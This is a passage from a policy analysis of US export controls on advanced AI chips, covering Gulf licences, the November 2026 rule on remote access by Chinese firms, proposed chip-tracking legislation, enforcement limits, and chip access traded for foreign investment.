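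Several parts of alignment cannot explain why only the Emirates moved up. Neither country is a democracy, and both were within reach of Iranian missiles. Just Security found no new Emirati concessions on China, and American officials had been uneasy about G42's Chinese ties for years. Export enforcement may have helped the Emirates, but BIS has published nothing that would let outsiders compare the two countries.

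Formal defence ties explain a little more. The Emirates have been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024, and in 2020 they signed the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established closer ties with Israel. Saudi Arabia is not a Major Defense Partner and has not signed the Accords, although it signed its own defence agreement with Washington in 2025. But the Emirates already had both advantages in November 2025, when their leading AI company received the same licence as Humain.

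The war came between that November and the following July, so the Emirates' part in the fighting is the best explanation for their upgrade, and it is the one American officials gave the Journal. It is probably not the only one. During the same months, Emirati officials suggested that G42 could become American-owned, and MGX put more money into American AI companies. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had also put $2 billion into the investment firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, so financial links with the president's family do not by themselves distinguish the two countries. The World Liberty deal, however, paid Trump himself.

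Israel does not fit this explanation neatly, because it fought Iran from the first day and did not get into A:5. But it had less to gain from promotion, since it belongs to A:6, whose members already receive AI chips without the licence that Gulf countries need.

Fighting alongside the United States is good evidence that a host will not seize American data centres on Iran's behalf, but poor evidence that it will prevent leakage to China, the risk that led Washington to restrict chip exports to the Gulf. The Emirates could fully support the United States against Iran and still want to keep China as a customer and trading partner. Rewarding military help with chips also gives other hosts a stronger incentive to join airstrikes than to improve customs checks.

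The upgrade does not guarantee that the Emirates will build more than Saudi Arabia. Satellite images suggest that work on Stargate UAE is continuing, but the war may make it harder to keep skilled staff. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the Emirates' AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. If foreign engineers leave because of the war, the Emirates could be allowed to buy more chips than the country can use.

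Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for similar terms. If Washington agrees, Morgan Lewis predicts that the July rule will be the template. That rule gives a country a better rank, but its companies still have to earn a place on a list. In seeking a place, Humain might face the same unanswered question about becoming an American company. Saudi Arabia created Humain as a national champion, so the kingdom would have as much reason as Abu Dhabi to refuse that change.

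## Conditions attached to chips

Until Humain is added to a list like G42's, it needs US government permission to import advanced chips, and the government can attach conditions to that permission. The United States has no authority over Saudi land or electricity, so most of its influence over a Saudi data centre comes from the chips inside.

A host country can get concrete, engineers and generators from many places, but only a few companies design the best AI chips, and most of them are American. The owner may also need American permission to transfer a chip to someone else, even inside a server made outside the United States. Permission for one batch does not cover the next. If owners replace their chips every three to six years, a data centre that runs for twelve years needs two to four sets. An owner who breaks the terms attached to one set may not get another.

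### What a licence can require

The most detailed conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published are for sales to China itself. Its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, a less powerful chip than the Blackwells that Humain and G42 buy. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions cover the buyer's physical security and its checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount that goes to American customers.

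BIS's 2024 programme for foreign data centres, since abolished, also required the host government to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure", as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

| Condition | Where BIS has used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | H200 sales to China; 2024 programme | A plan on paper may not match the site |
| Customer checks | H200 sales; November 2026 rule | Ownership records can be false |
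| Limits on who may rent | H200 sales; November 2026 rule | A permitted customer can pass on access |
| Limits on quantity | H200 sales; 2024 programme | A cap does not affect how buyers use the chips |
| Regular reports | 2024 programme; American companies' chips in the five countries named for diversion risk | BIS has to have time to read them |
| Inspections | 2024 programme | Officials need the host's consent to enter |
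| Promise from the host government | 2024 programme | BIS has to judge whether the host can keep it |

Much less is public about the Gulf licences, because American law generally keeps the contents of export licences confidential. The Commerce Department did not publish the security and reporting requirements it attached to Humain's and G42's licences in November 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether Humain may rent chips to a Chinese company, how often it must report, or whether American officials may count the servers.

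Some of the known terms concern money. In July 2026, BIS exempted approved Emirati companies from licensing and announced that the Emirates had reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure (Bureau of Industry and Security, *News and Updates*, 2026). These investments may be a good bargain for the United States, but they do not protect servers in Abu Dhabi.

Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed security plan would help a thief. But BIS could publish the general terms while withholding details such as camera positions. Without those terms, Congress and rival companies have to trust that a Gulf licence is at least as strict as the abolished programme.

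### How the November 2026 rule works

Licence conditions bind only companies that need a licence. Before November 2026, a Malaysian operator could import Nvidia chips without a licence and rent them to Alibaba. On 16 November, BIS released a rule that makes the licence requirement depend on who uses the computing power. The rule took effect three days later.

A company needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These foreign companies are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or another country under an American arms embargo.

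Suppose an operator in Finland orders servers and has Chinese customers. The sale would go roughly like this:

1. The server maker asks the operator for the results of its customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer.
2. If the operator cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knows about a restricted use. The server maker has to resolve the doubt before it ships.
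3. The server maker works out how much computing power the restricted companies get or will get. It has to count linked sites together.
4. If the total is above 12 million TPP, the server maker applies for a licence, and BIS decides case by case.
5. If it is not, the server maker can ship, but must tell the operator that a later change of customers may require a licence.
6. If the operator later goes over the limit, the operator has to get the licence, even if it bought the servers second-hand and had no part in importing them.

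National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this obliges a chip seller to know its customer's customers and, in some cases, whom those customers are working for. If a Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the Chinese company counts as a user. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

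In step 6 the chip stays in the same rack, but BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer", which it can license. This allows BIS to apply a law about shipping goods to a rental contract.

#### Linked sites

Data centres count as one if a network lets them share resources and balance work as a single system. For example, a Chinese customer might rent 200 of Nvidia's B200 chips at each of two sites. 200 chips are within the limit but 400 exceed it, so an operator that pools the sites needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve such customers from the rest.

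The provision does not obviously stop a company from renting some chips from each of many unrelated operators. Ten contracts for 700 H100s each would give it 7,000 chips without taking any single operator over the limit. Chips scattered this way would be adequate for answering customers' requests but poorly suited to training one large model, and connecting them into a single pool could bring them within the rule.

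Lawyers also give different accounts of how computing power counts towards the limit. WilmerHale describe a combined total for the access that restricted companies receive, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track computing power by customer group. The difference matters to an operator that rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese start-ups, which exceed the limit together but not individually. BIS could settle the point after comments close on 19 January 2027.

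#### Recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer's name and the amount of computing power.

TikTok is an obvious candidate for the exemption, since it depends on recommending videos. But if its parent, ByteDance, used the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a chatbot at night, it would lose the exemption. The operator would have to find out about the training, which it may not be able to do from its own records.

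The text is unclear even to an honest operator. Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption, because it gives operators that serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence.

#### The 90-day transition

Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Without one, they "face future export restrictions", so the threat is mainly to their next delivery of chips rather than to the chips already in place. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

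BIS also claims that some of this business was already illegal, because it reads its 2023 rules as covering data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with its earlier advice on renting. Katten recommend talking to a lawyer before reporting a past violation to BIS.

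Earlier in November, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That share would roughly satisfy BIS's reading of the 2023 rule but is far below what the new rule requires.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer exceeds the limit of 12,000,000 with its 758th H100. Newer chips are more powerful, so fewer of them are needed to reach the limit. National Law Review calculates the number for several current products, and the last column of the table compares the numbers for three of them with the capacity of a 100-megawatt site. The comparison assumes that such a site holds about 71,000 H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, or 35,000 Blackwell chips, the figure that Just Security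 uses for the Gulf licences.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Share of a 100-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | about 1.1% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 | about 1.0% |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 | about 0.6% |

Nvidia sells B300s in racks of 72, and four racks are enough to reach the limit. A 100-megawatt site full of B300s has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1.9 billion, nearly 160 times the limit. An operator that followed Nvidia's 51% rule with B200s could still rent 17,000 chips to Chinese companies, which is about 50 times the limit.

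The new limit, which corresponds to roughly one megawatt, is also low compared with earlier American policy. In May 2025, BIS advised sellers to look more closely at data centres of 10 megawatts or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import more than twice the new limit each year without a licence.

A company just under the limit could have 757 H100s. Running 16-bit operations at 40% of their theoretical speed, these chips would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice as many. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on that scale in about two years, but by then the model would be far out of date. The company could do more useful work by adapting an existing model.

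The rule therefore also covers many customers that pose little threat at the frontier. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan considered far too few to train a new frontier model, are about seven times the limit if they are B200s. But a low limit has the advantage of making it tedious to split a big order into small ones. A company would need 106 contracts to assemble 35,000 B200s in lots of 333.

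### What Congress may add

#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to regulate remote use of controlled equipment if that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House of Representatives has passed it, but the Senate has not, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

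BIS has already done by regulation much of what the bill would authorise. WilmerHale point out that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. An operator challenging the November rule could cite that position as evidence that BIS lacked the authority to issue it. The challenge would still be difficult because US export law exempts BIS from much of the usual judicial review, but the bill would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority.

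#### The Chip Security Act

To address smuggling, the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached forbidden users. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The mechanism could be software, hardware, a signal from the chip or periodic audits of the site.

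To check a chip's location, a trusted server would send it a message that only that chip can answer and time the reply. Neither the message nor the reply can travel faster than light in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer over fibre to a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow network can make a legally held chip seem farther away than it is, but it cannot make a smuggled chip seem closer.

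A smuggler could try to extract the chip's secret key and use it on another machine in Singapore to answer the location check. He could also leave the chip disconnected, and the government would then have to work out whether it was in China, in storage or broken. A location check would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad, because a chip in Malaysia that the company uses from Shanghai is still in Malaysia.

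In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's own representatives had told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing from them in writing. But the claim of infeasibility became harder to defend at the end of November, when Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

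The audits may be the weaker option. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would give an operator time to hide what it was doing. Rehman has no legal training and did little research, but the point is sound. The problem is more serious for loose servers in a warehouse than for thousands of chips connected to pipes and cables. The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among the mechanisms, so the department could satisfy the law with audits alone.

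#### Whether either will pass

Supporters hope to attach these measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 23 November the House version had no comparable provisions, while a proposed Senate amendment would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, called that day for Congress to pass the Chip Security Act (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). The two parties mostly agree here. In January a House committee voted 42 to 2 for another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip sales to China.

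Bills that have not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants tighter controls, is due to chair the committee that handles export legislation.

#### Standards for protecting model weights

None of these measures would set a common security standard for data centres that hold the weights of frontier models. The 2024 programme came closest. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* says it aimed for high standards of physical security and cybersecurity at sites with advanced AI systems. BIS abolished the programme in the November rule, along with an export control on the weights of advanced models that it had never enforced.

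American policy is therefore stricter about who rents a chip in Malaysia than about how an American company guards its best model there. The company has reason to protect a model that cost billions, but it would bear only part of the loss if China copied it. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security, the highest meant to resist the most capable states. A licence could require one of these levels for any site that holds the weights of a frontier model. But American companies in the Emirates and Malaysia can import chips without a licence, so another rule or a new law would have to impose the requirement on them.

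### How far Washington can enforce its terms

BIS is small for this job. In the 2024 fiscal year, it had fewer than 600 employees and $191 million from Congress. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a single 100-megawatt data centre earns slightly more than that in a month. BIS also controls many exports other than chips. On 20 November, the day after its data centre rule took effect, it took over control of gun silencer exports from the State Department.

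The rule deals with this shortage by making companies do the checking. That is probably the only way to cover data centres worldwide, but it relies on companies that make money from the sale. A server maker checks the operator's customer records, which are based on what customers tell the operator. The rule covers hidden control as well as ownership, but hidden control can go undetected. If a Chinese company rents through a Singaporean firm with a local nominee as its owner, everyone's paperwork can be in order.

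An operator can notice some warning signs without reading its customers' data. A new company with no products that books 5,000 chips for a year deserves questions, as does a customer whose bills someone else pays. Long, steady use of thousands of connected chips also suggests that a customer is training a model. These signs help only if the operator looks for them, and an operator that needs the rental income to repay its loans may prefer not to.

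Sellers' records are easier for BIS to obtain. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that in the Megaspeed case the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of "direct or indirect sales" to the company. Investigators can use such records to learn how many chips a company bought, but not to prove who used the chips on a particular day.

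#### Penalties

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay that maximum, $252 million, for sending $126 million of equipment to China through South Korea. In June the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million, half the value of the goods it had shipped to Huawei.

The maximum fine can deter a large company. If a seller expects to make a 30% profit on an illegal sale, a 15% chance of that fine is enough to cancel out the expected gain. The fine is much less of a deterrent to a shell company with no assets, because the company can close before the fine arrives, although its directors still risk prison.

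Fines also come years after the shipments. Applied Materials made its shipments in 2021 and 2022, and Bosch's began in 2020. A cluster of AI chips could train several models and go out of date before a fine arrived.

#### After delivery

Once chips are running abroad, the United States can blacklist their owner, block new shipments and press the host country to act. American suppliers can also withhold software updates and repairs, but none of these measures switches the chips off. In guidance issued earlier in 2026, BIS told bona fide operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had in operation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

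These penalties work best on companies that plan to keep growing. DayOne dropped Speedmatrix soon after the blacklisting, presumably because it needs American chips and customers for years to come. An operator that has just filled its building and intends to sell in three years has little reason to care about its next licence. Washington would then depend on the host country's police and courts, or on being able to sue an American company in the chain.

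Enforcement also depends on politics. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. More inspectors would not have prevented a delay of that kind. Beijing has called the new rule economic coercion and promised to respond, so officials may have the same reason to hesitate next time.

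### What it costs the industry

Nvidia warned in July that limits on remote access could have "a material impact on our business". It earns almost nothing from selling to data centres in China, so most of the sales at risk are to operators elsewhere that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to rent another 1.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, about 8% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone. Nvidia would lose all of those sales only if no other customers bought the chips.

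When a data centre operator in Johor loses a Chinese contract, another customer usually takes the capacity at present. But demand may not stay this strong, and an American customer will not necessarily replace the Chinese one. The operator and its bank bear more of that risk than Nvidia does.

Compliance costs also fall unevenly. Microsoft already employs export lawyers, whereas a small cloud company in Thailand may have to hire its first. Katten advises operators to write audit and termination rights into their contracts, and it advises lenders to treat a breach of export rules as a possible default. This will make some loans more expensive. It also gives banks a reason to ask operators who their tenants are, and banks can withhold money from those that refuse to answer.

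The low limit is harder to defend when the customer is harmless. Volvo Cars is based in Sweden but majority-owned by the Chinese group Geely. Read literally, the rule would require an operator in Finland to get an American licence before renting Volvo 334 B200s for work on driver assistance. BIS could approve the licence quickly, and refusing to exempt foreign subsidiaries does remove an easy way to evade the rule through shell companies. But if approval takes months, Volvo could rent the same chips in Virginia, where the rule does not apply.

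## Conditions attached to investment

Washington has also used access to chips to obtain money and to align foreign investment with American policy goals. A country or company gets chips, a faster decision or a loan, and in return it invests in the United States, accepts American ownership or limits its ties to China. The demand that G42 become a US company is part of this approach, which has taken four main forms.

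| Form | What Washington offers | What it wants in return | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching investment | Chips for the Emirates | Equal Emirati investment in the United States | Promise reaffirmed in July |
| Draft rule on large purchases | Permission to buy 200,000 chips or more | Investment in US data centres, or security guarantees | Withdrawn in March |
| Investor screening | Faster review of investments in the United States | Disclosure and few ties to China | Still a pilot in July |
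| Export support | Diplomatic help, faster licensing and finance | American content and no Chinese technology | First 33 packages approved in November |

### What the Emirates promised

In March 2025 the United Arab Emirates pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later the two governments signed their AI agreement. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the Emirates agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the Emirates. Bloomberg reported different terms, under which the Emirates would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips they received (*Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE*, NDTV, 2025).

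Whether the Emirates must match the Abu Dhabi campus in computing capacity or in dollars matters for security. Matching the campus's 5 gigawatts of capacity in the United States would cost about $150 billion if each gigawatt cost as much as Stargate UAE's first. Those American sites could take over some of the work if the campus closed, provided they had spare capacity. Matching the dollars might not add any spare computing power, because the money could go into gas terminals or factories.

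The $1.4 trillion is also hard to interpret. It averages $140 billion a year, four times the White House's figure of $35 billion for all Emirati direct investment in the United States in 2023. But direct investment leaves out small shareholdings and bonds. By a wider count, the Emirates had put more than $1 trillion into the American economy before the pledge, according to Semafor's *UAE pledges $1 trillion investment in US artificial intelligence, semiconductors, energy*. The pledge covers purchases as well as investments, so an order for Boeing aircraft might count.

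Some of the money would probably have come anyway. A March 2025 Reuters report in The Express Tribune said that the White House had not explained how the investments would reach $1.4 trillion, and that the companies had already announced some of the deals. The only entirely new deal seemed to be an aluminium smelter, which the Emirati company behind it had wanted to build for several years.

### Whether the chips waited for the money

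The Commerce Department held back chips while it waited for the United Arab Emirates to finalise its investments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick treated this as a crucial requirement, and the Emirates had not met it in October 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. The delay frustrated several administration officials as well as Nvidia's chief executive.

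The department then approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies in the Emirates, including Oracle. An American official told Bloomberg that these licences followed concrete Emirati plans to invest an equal amount in the United States. The timing of further licences would depend partly on how such plans progressed. Oracle's deliveries therefore depended partly on a foreign government's spending.

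It is less clear whether Washington pressed as hard for security. Before Trump's visit to the Gulf, officials had planned to allow the Emirates about 100,000 advanced chips a year, a figure that later rose to 500,000. Some officials thought the United States had got too little in return, especially on China, and that the security conditions in the May agreement were not detailed enough. The White House had said that the agreement contained strong protections against diversion of the chips. Both descriptions would fit an agreement that contained a general promise to prevent diversion.

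When the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Humain that November, it was still "engaging" with both companies about the security and reporting requirements, according to Pietsch (2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The number of chips evidently did not depend on the amount of investment pledged. Emirati G42 and Saudi Humain got the same allowance, although the White House had credited Saudi Arabia with $600 billion of investment, less than half the Emirati pledge.

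Washington has since given up most of its power to enforce the ten-year investment pledge. The July 2026 rule lets G42, Core42 and eight large American companies import chips into the Emirates without licences, so the Commerce Department can no longer make them wait for licences until the money arrives. It can still threaten not to renew G42's exemption, which comes up for renewal in April 2027. But the pledge runs until 2035, and the American companies' exemption has no end date.

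### How much has arrived

The US-UAE Business Council counted more than $100 billion of investment and trade deals between the two countries in the year after Trump's visit, according to Semafor's *UAE delivers on US investment pledge*. That is below the $140 billion average even with trade included. Yet in June 2026 Emirati and American officials reviewed a progress report that put the Emirates "significantly ahead" of their first-year investment targets, according to UAE Preferred's *HE Khaldoon Al Mubarak*. The Emirates could be below the average and still ahead of target if the targets start low and rise later. The council promotes trade between the two countries, and UAE Preferred promotes Emirati investment. A list of announced deals also does not show how much money has changed hands.

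The deals also differ in how much they add to American computing power. According to the US-UAE Business Council's *Delivering on Promises*, Mubadala Capital, part of an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, co-led a $1.375 billion funding round that gave new capital to Crusoe, a start-up that builds data centres. UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives* includes the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers in Texas among the UAE's achievements, but that deal transferred an existing company to new owners. The purchase price did not itself pay for new buildings, though the new owners may expand the company faster. Not all of the money was Emirati, since MGX's partners in the deal included the American investment firm BlackRock.

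Core42, G42's cloud company, obtained $550 million in financing from HSBC in June 2026 and leased 20 megawatts of capacity in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM. With the 60 megawatts planned in New York, it would have 80 megawatts in the United States, less than a tenth of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt.

### The attempt to apply the Gulf model everywhere

In March 2026, Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis revealed a draft rule that would have made investment a possible condition of large chip sales worldwide. The table lists the conditions they reported. The power figures assume Blackwell chips at the same ratio as the Gulf licences, 35,000 chips for 100 megawatts.

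| Size of installation | Approximate power | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Up to 3 megawatts | A licence, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that stops them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Up to 290 megawatts | Assurances from the host government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Up to 570 megawatts | Visits by American export officials |
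| 200,000 chips or more | 570 megawatts or more | Investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The Biden administration had exempted close allies from its national caps, but this draft would have applied to them too. France's planned gigawatt campus near Paris would need about 350,000 Blackwell chips, enough to reach the top threshold, so France might have had to finance data centres in America to get permission to import them.

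The lower tiers would have addressed security problems. Export officials who visit a site can count chips, and a host government that has given assurances has more reason to prosecute smugglers. Investment does not address these problems, because a data centre in Texas does not make it harder to move chips out of one in Thailand. If a buyer could choose between investing and giving security guarantees, as the Reuters account suggests, a rich country might have paid to avoid the stricter safeguards.

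Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a former Biden official, told Reuters that the rule could help prevent diversion. But Khan thought the worldwide licence requirement was too broad and worried that the administration meant to use it to bargain with allies. The Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its Gulf agreements, in which Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had agreed to invest in the United States.

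The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after the Reuters report. An official called it preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department's November rule concentrates on who uses foreign data centres. Investment is not among the considerations BIS has published for licences in Malaysia and the four other countries it named for diversion risk. But BIS does consider American foreign policy, a term broad enough to allow informal bargaining.

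A general matching rule would also have favoured rich hosts over trustworthy ones. At Stargate UAE's price, a data centre with 200,000 Blackwells would cost about $17 billion, and a country that had to match that investment would need another $17 billion. Abu Dhabi can afford that and may earn a good return. Malaysia would find it much harder, even if it had excellent customs checks.

### Faster reviews for investors who avoid China

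Encouraging foreign governments to invest in American data centres creates another security problem, because their funds may gain influence over companies that hold valuable models. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews such investments for national security risks. It can impose conditions, such as denying an investor access to technical information, and the president can block a deal.

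Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investors and an easier path for those from allied and partner countries. To qualify for the easier path, investors had to "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries" (quoted in HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes the policy's aim as attracting more foreign investment while tightening control of Chinese capital.

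Under the resulting Known Investor Program, an investor would give CFIUS detailed information about itself before it has a deal to submit, so officials would have less to investigate when the deal arrives. A full review can take 90 days, and a fund that can close sooner has an advantage over other bidders. CFIUS has been testing the idea since May 2025 with some of its most frequent foreign filers, who answer a longer questionnaire than usual. The programme does not exempt them from review.

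In February 2026 the Treasury published proposed criteria for the CFIUS Known Investor Program for comment. The criteria are not limited to particular countries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). According to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*, an investor would need a history of dealing with CFIUS, a clean compliance record and few ties to adversary countries through its owners, managers, staff or suppliers.

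Judging investors individually is fairer than judging them by nationality, but a state can divide its money among several funds. Lawfare reports that when G42 gave up its Chinese investments, control of them passed to a new investment vehicle under Sheikh Tahnoon, who also controls G42. Officials who reviewed only G42's accounts would see that it had cut its financial ties to China. They would have to review everything Tahnoon controls to see that he had kept the Chinese holdings.

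Mubadala is harder to judge because it still invests in China while its subsidiary finances Crusoe in America. If "few ties" meant no Chinese investments, the programme might exclude many of the large funds that Washington wants to attract. A looser standard would bring in more capital but give those funds less reason to leave China.

Investment screening can protect American companies from a dangerous shareholder. It does little to protect chips or models in Abu Dhabi, where an American developer may rent its data centre from a company that owns none of its shares. The threat of slower reviews might still influence a host country whose funds often invest in the United States, though a delay of a few months is a mild punishment.

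### Help for approved exports

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, helps American suppliers and sets conditions on what they sell. Companies form a consortium and propose a package with five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The government then promotes approved packages to foreign buyers. Agencies now call the program the American SI Exports Program, following the official change in wording to "super intelligence".

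No member of a consortium may be Chinese or under majority Chinese control, and the package must exclude Chinese technology from all its key layers, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. The company that owns the model must be at least 51% American. The Commerce Department presumes that hardware is American enough if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Packages built around chips made in Taiwan may have trouble meeting that test, but failing it would lose them only the presumption.

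These conditions mainly cover suppliers, but many leakage cases involve customers. A package with no Chinese components could still serve a Chinese company that uses a local firm as a front. The department does consider export controls and end use when it chooses packages, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*.

The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November it named the first 33 approved consortia, which get introductions to foreign governments, faster export reviews and priority for federal finance. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that, from 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

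*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The software company Salesforce may be an example. It says that governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology, so it may need little help to win another government customer. Its package also centres on software, which raises different security questions from a shipment of chips. The programme's criteria favour countries where American help could sway a choice between American and Chinese suppliers, but officials have to guess what the buyer would do without that help.

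#### What the money can do

Two federal agencies may provide finance. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans. The International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) invests in projects abroad, lends to them and insures them against political risks.

In May 2026 EXIM launched an AI initiative that it said would unlock "potentially billions in financing" (EXIM, 2026). The bank now counts more foreign components when it decides how much of an approved sale it can support. Alper and Nellis report in *Trump administration seeks to supercharge US AI exports with billions in financing* that the Commerce Department must license sensitive chips before a financing deal closes, so buyers cannot use the bank to get around export controls.

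The DFC has room for $205 billion of investments and wants to counter Chinese influence in telecommunications and technology, according to Infobae's *La Corporación Financiera de Desarrollo Internacional de EE.UU. apunta a El Salvador* (2026). If a host country seized a data centre covered by the DFC's political risk insurance, the owner could recover money from the DFC, and the US government would have its own reason to pursue the host. However, American taxpayers would bear some of the risk of building there.

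In El Salvador, an approved package is still far from being a working data centre. Dell leads a consortium for the country, and the proposed system would use Nvidia technology. The approval added the package to an official catalogue but did not commit anyone to buy it, according to Revista E&N's *El Salvador*. The catalogue entry does not specify the computing capacity or who would use it. EXIM and the DFC are discussing finance but have committed nothing, according to Revista E&N's *EE.UU. considera financiar centros de datos en El Salvador*. Construction could begin in the first half of 2027 if the project secures the money, although Trump has threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad.

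The Salvadoran state would own the site. If American loans paid for it, the lender could set terms for its use and withhold later payments if the state broke them. This leverage could last for years after the chips arrived. But enforcing the terms could lose the US government money, because if Washington stopped further deliveries, the data centre might earn too little to repay the loan.

### Whether shared ownership binds a host

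Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that shared ownership binds a host more firmly than rules do. A new administration can abandon a rule within months, as Trump's did with the AI Diffusion Rule, and companies can look for ways around it. An investor that owns part of an American AI company loses money if the company suffers. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there was "a genuine lock-in effect between American hyperscalers and the Gulf". The National's *US-UAE investment surged in year since Trump visit, report says* (2026) quotes the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, as saying "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying".

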